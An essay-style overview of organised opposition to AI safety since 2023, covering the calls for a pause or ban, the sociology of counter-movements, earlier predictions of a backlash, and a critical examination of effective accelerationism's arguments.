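# Organised opposition to AI safety since 2023, and the earlier warnings of a backlash

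## Calls to restrain AI and what a counter-movement is

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The term also covers the political effort to make companies and governments act on that study. Since 2023, investors, AI companies, politicians and online activists have organised against this political effort by campaigning against bills, lobbying to override state laws and spending money on elections. Few call themselves opponents of safety. Many say they oppose particular rules because they expect those rules to do more harm than good.

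Some writers on AI risk had warned since the 2000s that asking society to restrain AI would create a strong opposing force. Restraint here means any proposal to slow, pause, attach conditions to or forbid the development of AI. To judge the warning, we need to know what people actually asked for and what sort of opposition would support it. Corporate lobbying and scholarly disagreement are not enough, because both have always existed and were easy to predict.

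### Relinquishment

The strongest form of restraint is relinquishment, a decision not to develop a dangerous technology at all. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the word famous with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in Wired (2000). He wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, by which he meant machines at least as intelligent as people. He thought computing power would make such machines possible by about 2030.

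Joy worried that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious act could spread without limit. He also thought the technologies differed from twentieth-century weapons, which governments had built in their own laboratories and which, in the case of nuclear bombs, needed rare materials. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and much of what a malicious person would need was knowledge, which anyone can copy. Joy rejected defensive shields because he thought they were unworkable in the time available and about as dangerous as the technologies they would guard against. The remaining option was relinquishment, which he defined as "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

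This is looser than the sense given above, since one can limit a technology without giving it up. But Joy's model was a case of giving one up, in which the United States abandoned the development of biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the first convention but went on running a large secret biological weapons programme, and no industry stood to lose a market when governments gave up such weapons.

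Joy recognised that commerce would make his proposal harder to carry out. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside private companies, so the need for verification would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He expected inspection to meet "strong resistance to this loss of privacy and freedom of action", but said little about who would organise it.

For most of the next two decades, most writers on AI risk set relinquishment aside because it seemed to require almost every country and company to go along. If only careful developers obeyed a ban, the others would continue the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, wrote in a note to his 2023 TIME article that he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives because he did not expect a worldwide ban to be an option.

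### The calls of 2023

That article was one of several public calls for restraint in 2023, the year after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had made the technology familiar. The first to reach a wide audience was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 29 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that included every key actor and that outsiders could verify, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check, while AI development in general continued.

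Business Insider's early coverage reported 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced that the institute's founder, one of the field's most eminent researchers, had signed. The count on the letter's page later passed 31,000, but no major laboratory paused.

Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article published the same day, he argued that anyone who built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and that a six-month pause would not change this. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of specialised chips used to train AI models,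 track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he wrote, the member countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another of the field's founding figures. Meta's leaders did not. The statement names no measures, so almost anyone worried about AI could sign it. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the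 aim was to "open up discussion". The signatures are therefore good evidence that the heads of these companies were willing to call the risk serious in public, but almost no evidence that they would accept any particular limit on their work.

The United Kingdom held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The declaration recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It says that the developers of these models bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encourages them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. It also mentions a "pro-innovation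 and proportionate" approach to regulation, and contains no pause or licensing scheme.

On the second day a smaller group went further. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading AI companies backed testing new models before and after release, with governments taking a growing part in the tests. The group did not include China, but it did include Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement. The British government launched an AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests. The agreed text gave governments no power to block a model's release because it had done badly in them.

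### Pause, ban, licence, test

The calls to restrain AI included at least four different demands, though people often speak of them as one demand to "slow down AI". The differences matter for what follows.

A pause stops a defined kind of work temporarily. The March letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A ban has no end date, although it may set conditions for being lifted. Yudkowsky's moratorium was a ban, as was the prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. That prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it.

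Under licensing, work continues, but a developer needs permission, which an authority may refuse. The institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter on AI licensing in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. Testing and disclosure are the least demanding measures. The developer looks for dangerous capabilities and reports what it finds, but still decides whether to release unless another rule prevents it.

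An argument against one of these proposals may not apply to the others. The objection that China would never join is a serious one against a worldwide ban, but it hardly affects the case for a duty to publish test results. Similarly, the objection that six months is too short to solve anything applies to the pause but not to a licence. The proposals also affect different interests. In 2023 a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped a handful of laboratories, whereas a broad licensing scheme could have reached a start-up that had never trained such a large model.

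Within two days of publication, some readers had taken Yudkowsky's TIME article as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign a treaty, and others as a call for violence. He replied that he had proposed law and treaty, backed by force as all law is, and that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by a country whose data centre the allies had bombed. He has a point about the text, but he had also granted that an alliance threatening to strike non-members would be extraordinary, and a reader could understand his proposal correctly and still be appalled by it.

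Advocates of restraint also contributed to the confusion. The March letter combined its call for a pause with requests for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, certification and legal liability. The same institute endorsed licensing in October and a prohibition two years later. Someone who opposed a modest testing rule as a step towards a ban might have been wrong about the rule's sponsors, but the ban was a real proposal. Such an argument is fair if the critic says openly that the objection is to the next step, rather than presenting the milder proposal as the stronger one.

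### What makes opposition a counter-movement

In sociology, a counter-movement is an organised effort that forms to oppose the demands of an existing movement. The standard account is David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996). It describes such opponents as making rival claims on the state and competing for the attention of the media and the wider public, in a passage quoted in Brulle and Aronczyk's *Environmental Countermovements* (2019). The two sides then respond to each other, often for decades.

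Meyer and Staggenborg give three conditions under which a counter-movement tends to form:

- The original movement shows signs of success.
- Its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population.
- Political allies are available to help the opponents organise.

People are unlikely to spend years fighting a cause that is making no progress, and they have little reason to join a counter-movement if they would lose nothing from the cause's success. Those who do join need money, access and somewhere to meet.

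Abortion in the United States illustrates these conditions. Staggenborg's *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024) describes how opponents were already organising around 1970, when several states had loosened their laws and the first freestanding clinic had opened in New York. They could draw on the infrastructure of the Catholic Church. In 1973 the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade*, and defeat spurred opponents to mobilise further. When the Court overturned that ruling in 2022, defeat instead spurred abortion-rights supporters. The opponents' early start matters for the theory because it shows that signs of the other side gaining were enough to mobilise them before a final defeat.

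Staggenborg also reports that when the Supreme Court upheld *Roe* in 1992 but allowed new restrictions, both sides were quick to claim they had lost, because a threat helps rally supporters. Campaigners for AI restraint have the same reason to make their opponents sound formidable, as do their opponents to make regulation sound imminent, so claims about the strength of an opposing camp call for caution.

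A counter-movement can differ from the movement it opposes. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), a study of 26 gun-control and 29 gun-rights groups in the United States between 1945 and 2015, found marked asymmetries between the two sides, where earlier theory had assumed a rough balance. Counter-movements can also have motives other than money. Brulle and Aronczyk cite an older view that counter-movements typically represent economic interests which the first movement directly challenges, and they agree that elites often drive them. But in the opposition to climate policy they find a strong ideological strand alongside the industries defending their markets. The definition of a counter-movement should therefore not depend on who funds it, and whether profit drives the opposition to AI restraint is a question for evidence.

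Routine lobbying is different from a counter-movement. A company lobbies officials over a rule that affects its business, and would do so whether or not a movement supported the rule. In 2022, while European officials were deciding which systems the EU's planned AI Act should treat as high-risk, OpenAI told them that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI was trying to influence a law, and this may have had an effect, but it was not rallying the public against people who wanted AI restrained.

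The other is intellectual disagreement. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the website Extropy.org about a month after Joy's essay, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject. Its tone is hostile, but it is still intellectual disagreement. A counter-movement requires people who organise, persist, and press their own demands on the state or the public in response to others pressing the opposite ones.

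Lobbying and argument are not sharply separate from a counter-movement. A company's lobbying can become part of one if the company starts paying for groups that recruit voters to the cause, and an argument can become the movement's shared belief. Effective accelerationism, an online movement for developing AI as fast as possible without imposed limits, began much closer to an argument than to an organised counter-movement.

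## The predictions of organised opposition and what they said

People use the word "backlash" for two different fears about AI. One is that the public will turn against the technology itself, for instance over lost jobs. Such anger is mostly directed at the companies that build AI, and it helps anyone who wants to restrain them. The other is that investors, companies, researchers or voters will organise to stop proposals to slow or forbid AI. A country can have both at once, but this section covers only the second.

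The prediction that calls for restraint will produce such a mobilisation combines five claims:

- Organised opposition to restraint appears.
- Calls for restraint provoke it.
- Profit drives it.
- Advocates of restraint lose AI researchers and companies as allies.
- The opposition defeats restraint.

Most of these claims can be true without the others. If AI companies would fight any costly rule, whoever proposed it and however politely, then opposition would appear and profit would drive it, but campaigners would not have provoked it and could not have prevented it by keeping quiet. The advice people tend to draw from the prediction, to avoid asking for restraint, depends mainly on the claims about provocation and allies.

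Joy did not say who would organise the resistance he expected. Later writers were more specific, though hardly any made all five claims.

### Cosmists, Terrans and opposing factions

In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper that condenses his 2005 book, Hugo de Garis predicted that whether to build superhuman machines would be the dominant question in global politics this century. De Garis was a computer scientist running a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China. He called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He predicted that Cosmists would want to build them and Terrans would want to prevent it. A third group, Cyborgs, would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, but he expected the Terrans to lump them in with the Cosmists, leaving two camps.

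In de Garis's scenario, making household robots and other products with artificial brains becomes the world's largest industry, and the products grow smarter every year. As they approach human intelligence, a debate among technical people spreads to the public, and political parties form around it. Then people panic, and some assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans plan a first strike because it will be too late to stop the artilects once they exist. The Cosmists have been following the Terrans' arguments, so they see the strike coming and arm themselves. De Garis expected the resulting war to kill billions of people.

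This is nearly the reverse of the backlash prediction. In de Garis's story the builders come first and the Terrans, who want restraint, organise in reaction, so the Terrans are the counter-movement by the sociologists' definition. The Cosmists do react to the Terrans, since the killings and sabotage harden their resolve, but they would want to build artilects even if no Terran had ever objected. De Garis gave them a near-religious motive, the creation of a higher form of being. He also thought the industry's size would make it very hard to stop, and that military rivalry would make it harder still, because neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead. He treated profit as one of several forces and ranked it below military rivalry.

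His evidence was thin. He predicted billions of deaths by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He inferred that humanity would split about evenly because votes at the end of his talks usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60, but people who attend talks on godlike machines are not a representative sample. He also noticed that most of them, like him, felt torn about the question, and ambivalent people seem unlikely to fight a war of extermination. Still, he saw that the builders might be motivated by ideology as well as self-interest, which most later writers missed.

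Yudkowsky was thinking at about the same time about how many people a plan needs. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that he had drafted by August 2006, sorted plans for reducing a risk into three kinds:

- A local strategy needs enough money, talent and will in one place to carry out some particular task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group to go along, such as most legislators in a country or most countries in the world.
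- A unanimous strategy needs every one of them, because a single holdout can ruin it.

Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting or relinquishing a technology tends to require unanimity, which Yudkowsky thought impossible.

He wrote that supporters of a majoritarian strategy must build a movement over decades, make it a force in public policy and carry it through to "victory over opposing factions". He granted that some movements had managed this, but warned that history books focus on those and neglect the vast majority that came to nothing. He said that anyone unwilling to devote a whole life to such a plan should not bother, and that even one life would not be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for a local project would also be hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a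 global political change.

Yudkowsky predicted opponents, but he treated them as an ordinary part of politics, since any movement that wants a law will face opposition. He did not suggest in the passage that calling for a slowdown would create these opponents or make them more numerous or determined. He also did not say who they would be or what they would want.

Yudkowsky thought relinquishment was hopeless because one defector might be enough to cause a catastrophe, not because opponents would defeat it. A majoritarian strategy can work for AI if most AIs are safe and can protect people from the few that are not. It would fail if a single AI could destroy humanity whatever the others did, and nothing could stop researchers from building one AI after another. Yudkowsky compared this situation to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. Persuading nearly every country to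 stop would only slow the dealing. This argument would hold even without a counter-movement, so it isn't a prediction that one would win.

His own plan at the time was local. He wanted someone to work out how to build a reliably benevolent AI before anyone built a powerful AI to a lower standard. In his 2023 TIME article, he called for something close to the unanimous strategy he had earlier ruled out.

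### Lobbying and the tobacco strategy

Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. They counted regulation among the more promising proposals, but said it might fail because lobbying shapes legislation and many established groups would have an economic interest in advancing or slowing AGI.

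The words "or retarding" show that Sotala and Yampolskiy expected lobbying money on both sides. An industry that AI threatened to replace, for example, might lobby for restraint. They did not say which side would be stronger, and like Yudkowsky they treated lobbying as a permanent part of politics that any proposal would face.

Sotala and Yampolskiy said more about the people who build AI. They wrote that rules might not work if developers obeyed only the letter of the law, while thinking the rules a nuisance and the fears overblown. Convincing governments might not be enough, and someone might also have to convince the much larger group of people working in the field. This is close to the claim about lost allies, except that advocates of regulation have yet to win these developers over. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not suggest that asking for regulation would drive them away.

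Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable, and their reasons, like Yudkowsky's, had little to do with organised opponents. One was that no one had ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI. An advocate of relinquishment had offered China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's renunciation of firearms in the 1600s as precedents. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. They also reported the objection that a ban would move the work to another country.

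The most detailed prediction came from Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. In the institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), his summary of a paper he published that year, he asked whether companies or others might use doubts about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) the way the tobacco industry had used doubts about whether smoking causes cancer.

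The tobacco strategy dates from the 1950s. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, executives of several US cigarette companies met in December 1953 to discuss what to do if new research led the government to restrict smoking. They chose to call for further study rather than dispute the results directly. A company can make regulation look premature without proving its product safe, by persuading officials and the public that scientists have not settled the question. Baum traced the same approach through later disputes over acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. Industries usually pursued it together with people who opposed regulation on principle, and they cared little whether they persuaded other scientists.

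Baum called this politicised scepticism, meaning public doubt about a risk that aims at something other than better understanding. Intellectual scepticism does aim at understanding, and research needs it. Baum acknowledged that a single statement can have both motives. A dishonest campaign can also take its best arguments from an honest sceptic. Showing that a campaign exists therefore requires evidence about who is paying for the doubt or what they hope to get from it, not just examples of prominent people who doubt the risk.

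He found very little in 2018 that met that test. Sceptics about superintelligence were not running advertising campaigns, and they rarely attacked the scholars they disagreed with. When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article with a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, to Donald Trump, he added an apology, which people running a tobacco campaign would not do.

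Baum did find hints of politics. Some AI academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. They had reason to worry, because grand promises had failed before and a critical report in 1973 had led Britain's research council to slash its support for AI. Some technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, had also voiced doubts. One observer had guessed that Zuckerberg wanted the public to think of software as tame, but Baum acknowledged that this might be conjecture.

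Baum thought there was no campaign because companies generally take up this kind of scepticism only when profits are at stake, and in 2018 no one knew how profitable AGI would be. If it became profitable, he expected companies to be highly motivated to protect it from outside restrictions. Their own researchers' opinions might not prevent this. A survey had found 45 AGI projects, only two of which dismissed concerns about the risks, but ExxonMobil had cast doubt on climate change in its publicity even though its own scientists had confirmed it.

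He also gave reasons why the AI industry might behave better than the tobacco industry had. The founders of Facebook and Google held a majority of the votes in their companies, so they could resist pressure from other shareholders. A survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs also found that they mostly held liberal views, although they tended to oppose government regulation, which is an important exception here.

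If a campaign did come, Baum thought it could work even better than the earlier ones, for four reasons:

- The people who know most about the technology are the ones building it. It is as if the agronomists who grow tobacco were also the experts on whether it causes cancer.
- Many AI researchers were already sceptical for reasons of their own. A campaign could point to experts whom no company had paid.
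- The uncertainty may never go away. Forecasts of climate change rest on fairly simple physics, but no one has comparably simple laws of intelligence, and no one can safely test a machine whose existence might be the catastrophe.
- Some of the companies run search engines and social networks, so they can reach the public in ways that tobacco firms never could.

Each of these makes doubt about superintelligence easier to spread and harder to dispel. They are less relevant to a fight over a particular bill, because a company can accept that AI may be dangerous and still argue that a rule is badly drafted, too expensive or likely to help China. Baum's paper covers one tactic that opponents of restraint might use, and a large opposition could form without it.

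Baum also foresaw that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit critical of the industry, contends that AI executives have done something like this by using talk of existential risk as a strategy. If so, Baum was wrong about the tobacco strategy but might still be right that profit shapes what companies say about risk.

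Baum's position on provocation lies somewhere in between. The prospect of rules that threaten profits sets off the campaign, so a call for restraint matters to the extent that it makes such rules more likely, and a call that politicians ignore should provoke nobody. He thought the history of such campaigns gave more reason to expect harm from them. But he allowed that a campaign might not be a bad thing, because the sceptics might be right about superintelligence, and even if they were wrong, regulation might do more harm than good.

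### Losing the goodwill of AI companies

By 2022, many people concerned about AI risk had come to fear losing companies' goodwill more than what the companies would spend. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out this worry in a post that August. Katja Grace (2022) summarised his objections and replied to them, along with many others, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay published that December.

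As Grace reported it, Alexander argued that the field was unusual in that people who worried about AI and people who built it were often friends, and some of the worriers had gone on to run AI companies. These friendships helped to ensure that the companies took safety seriously. To agitate for slower progress would be to "defect" against these friends, and might lose that benefit. Alexander added that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, leaving the reckless ones to get there first. Similarly, a slowdown would mainly affect the United States and let other countries overtake it.

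Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected that an attempt to slow AI through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought it would also backfire, because AI researchers would come to see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace also cites Yudkowsky's worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading laboratories, a point he had not made in his chapter.

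Bostrom had described something similar in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Grace reproduces in a note. He imagined a policymaker who proposes to cut funding for a field because it might lead to some hypothetical technology. She can expect "a howl of opposition from the research community", who will tell her that someone else will develop the technology anyway. In Bostrom's example, as in Byrnes's remark, the proposal itself provokes the opposition. The opponents are scientists defending their work and funding, and no company has to be involved.

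Grace first objected to the word "defecting". She argued that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful does not betray them. If they would retaliate, people should say "we might get punished" rather than "we shouldn't defect". She is right that these are different claims and that the moral language puts the burden on the wrong side. But the backlash prediction is about the punishment, and researchers who have no right to be angry may still be angry and stop returning calls.

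Her other arguments do bear on what would happen. Most researchers do not want to destroy the world, and many share the concern. In the survey she cited, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. People with that view might welcome a rule that slowed everyone down together. But someone can think a technology is dangerous and still resent limits on their own work on it, and the survey does not show how many would.

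Grace also asked who "we" are. If a call for slower AI would look like betrayal coming from the AI safety community, people outside it could make the call, since they have no friends to lose in either camp and as much at stake as anyone. This is a good answer to Alexander's worry about a particular set of friendships, but it works only if the companies can tell the two groups apart and bother to do so. A company facing costly legislation may well blame everyone who has warned about AI.

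Grace thought restraint did not have to lose, because people greatly overrated the economic forces behind technology. She listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed down over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and genetically modified food. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The vaccine case is weaker than it looks, because the regulator already had the power to refuse trials, whereas advocates of restraining AI must first win that power in a political fight. Nuclear energy is a better example, because a wealthy industry had a great deal at stake and still lost much of it.

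Grace only tentatively favoured trying to slow AI. She granted that the people who control AI development might respond badly, but objected that others had treated this possibility as a reason not to think about the subject.

### Who made which claim

The table sets each author against the five claims. The entries for Alexander, Byrnes and Bostrom cover only the arguments described above.

| Author | Opposition appears | Calls for restraint provoke it | Profit drives it | Researchers and companies lost as allies | Restraint defeated |
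|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis (2005, 2008) | Yes, as political parties and then armies | Partly: Cosmists harden when Terrans attack | Partly, with ideology and military rivalry | Not discussed | Left open |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Yes, as an ordinary cost of politics | No | No | Not in the chapter, but a later worry | Relinquishment fails, because of holdouts |
| Bostrom (2014) | Yes, among scientists | Yes | No | Implied | Scientists say that blocking research is futile |
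| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) | Yes, with lobbying on both sides | No | Yes | Developers need convincing | Relinquishment not viable, regulation uncertain |
| Baum (2018) | Possible, but little sign of it yet | Only through the threat of costly rules | Yes | Some experts have an incentive to doubt the risk | A campaign could be highly effective |
| Alexander (2022) | Not as an organised force | Yes | No | Yes | A slowdown would favour the reckless |
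| Byrnes (by 2022) | Yes, though he does not say how organised | Yes | Partly, through jobs and business | Yes | Yes |
| Grace (2022) | Possible | Possible | Thinks economic forces overrated | Disputes it | Disputes it |

Byrnes comes closest to making the whole prediction, but he did so in a couple of sentences and did not explain how AI researchers' resentment would become a political force. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected interest groups to lobby for their own interests, and Baum expected companies to act when rules threatened their profits. They wrote the most about money and the least about whether calls for restraint would provoke opposition. Bostrom, Alexander and Byrnes thought that asking for restraint would itself make enemies, but they were thinking mostly of scientists and engineers who would feel attacked. The claim that experts long predicted a well-funded backlash provoked by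 calls for restraint therefore combines two predictions that different people made about different opponents.

The predictions are also not independent, so their number is weak evidence of their reliability. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also supported Yudkowsky's work, and his survey with Yampolskiy draws on both Yudkowsky and de Garis. Grace and Alexander belonged to the same small circle of people, who had discussed these questions with one another for years.

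The predictions also differ in how easily events could prove them wrong. De Garis placed his war in the second half of this century, so it can't be tested yet. Yudkowsky's "opposing factions" could be almost anyone, and it would be strange if a movement to slow AI had met none. Baum's prediction is much easier to test because he named a condition and a method. If AI became very profitable and governments threatened to restrict it, companies should start spending money to make the public doubt the risk.

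Of these writers, only de Garis expected opponents who would find building superhuman machines inspiring. The others expected opponents with something to lose, such as profits, funding or a reputation. De Garis's Cosmists want the machines for their own sake and would want them even if there were no money in it. In 2008 this was probably the part of his paper that looked most like science fiction.

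## Effective accelerationism as a movement against restraint

In 2022 a handful of people on Twitter began calling themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. They argued, much as de Garis had imagined his Cosmists would, that humanity should build smarter machines as fast as it could. Some welcomed the idea that such machines would one day carry intelligence beyond the human species. They had no organisation and no politicians on their side, but by the end of 2023 some of Silicon Valley's best-known investors had adopted the name.

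### The posts of 2022

In May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos posted "Introducing effective accelerationism", which he later admitted was partly a joke. At about the same time, he and three other pseudonymous authors published a newsletter post, which the Internet Archive saved on 2 June. On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of brief points on Substack. All this came months before ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause.

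Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and was starting a company, Extropic, to build AI hardware. The name "effective accelerationism", which he and his friends chose, mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that counts AI among the greatest dangers. It also borrows from an older accelerationism associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a force that remakes society whether or not people want it to.

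The founders openly named their opponents. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contrasts their view with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA", meaning effective altruists who oppose building AI as capable as people. Verdon was blunter in a public Twitter discussion with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to a transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said the founders bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and decided to troll a popular movement.

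Bayeslord worried more specifically that people with ideas like Nick Bostrom's would soon be in a position to act on them. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considered what would happen if some future invention let a small group destroy civilisation, and concluded that only very intensive policing and effective global governance could then prevent it. Bayeslord took this as a recommendation of a "global panopticon", which is unfair because Bostrom's claim was conditional. Bayeslord's fear also came from seeing Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and a major funder of effective altruism, gain political influence. (Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.) The founders were therefore reacting to a philosophy and its donors at a time when no government was seriously considering a halt to AI.

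### The case for speed

Verdon's argument begins with the physics of Jeremy England, who studies how matter can organise itself when driven by an outside source of energy. A process that produces an amount of entropy S (roughly, energy spread out so that it can no longer do work) is more likely than the same process run backwards by a factor of e^(S/k), where k is a physical constant. Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. On their account, life does this, intelligence does it better, and companies and states do it on a larger scale. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the organisations that make the best use of them. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

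The formula does not support this. It describes how hard a process is to undo and does not rank all possible futures by how much entropy they produce. A forest would produce entropy much faster by burning down today, yet forests stand for centuries, because what happens also depends on how easily matter can get from one state to another.

The moral step is even weaker. A commenter on the post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death would return nutrients to the ecosystem. Some accelerationists reply that fighting the universe is pointless. But if the outcome is inevitable, nobody needs a movement to speed it up, and if it isn't, we still need a reason to want it.

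Verdon and bayeslord's reason is that more intelligence and consciousness would be good. They expect evolution to favour conscious machines over "zombie" ones, but this is a guess that nobody knows how to test. They also write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Readers who fear that machines will replace people will find that fear confirmed here, along with the claim that replacement would be acceptable.

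Verdon and bayeslord base their premise about markets on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of a market consists of firms growing at 2 per cent a year and half of firms growing at 8 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, but the faster firms soon make up more of the market, so the average rises, at first by about 0.09 percentage points a year. If every firm grew at 5 per cent, selection could not raise the average. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that regulators slow progress when they make everyone do things the same way. They add that officials rely on crude models of a chaotic system, and that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. In the discussion with Andreessen, Verdon cited covid, saying that American states tried different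 policies and learned from the results, while China made one early bet for the whole country.

This is a good argument about mistakes that people survive, because trial and error needs someone left to learn from the error. But if one badly built AI could kill everyone, more variety among developers makes it more likely that one of them builds it. Fisher's "fitness" also measures only growth, so a firm that grows by imposing risks on everyone else counts as fit.

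Verdon concedes that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but replies that a central authority can fail too, and that its failures happen everywhere at once. That is a serious objection to a world body controlling every large computer. It has little force against a rule that developers must test their models and publish the results, because such a rule leaves them free to experiment and gives their rivals more to learn from. The covid example counts against him, because the states that experimented were governments imposing rules. By the same logic, each state should write its own AI law, which investors who liked e/acc later spent heavily to prevent.

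Andreessen contributed most to the premise that delay leads to deaths. He told the founders in the same discussion that society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that all the missed gains in human welfare counted as a loss. Moment of Zen, a podcast on which the founders debated AI safety, lists among its topics the claim that "doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost". 404 Media reported that by October 2023 Andreessen was calling preventable deaths that result from holding AI back "a form of murder".

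Calling a pause in AI development "murder" goes too far, because by that standard voting against a research budget would also be murder. But the harm from delay is real, and we can estimate it roughly. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, postponing that benefit by six months would mean three million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a six-month pause would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by roughly one in 2,700. The median researcher in the survey Grace cited put that chance at 5 to 10 per cent, so removing less than a hundredth of the risk would be enough.

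An accelerationist can answer that a pause might not lower the risk at all, and might raise it by letting someone careless take the lead. Both sides agree that delay does some harm, and their main disagreement seems to be about whether it reduces the risk. In any case, requiring developers to report AI test results would delay a cancer drug very little.

### From anonymous accounts to Andreessen

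Most people who took up the label probably never worked through the thermodynamics. The founders deliberately kept their posts short. In the discussion with Andreessen, Bayeslord said that they did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, and that being hard to read had given critics less to attack. Verdon called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". He said that talented friends had despaired after reading about AI doom, and that he wanted a culture that would get them building again. In a later interview, AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he argued that memes come before capital and technology because culture shapes what people buy and vote for.

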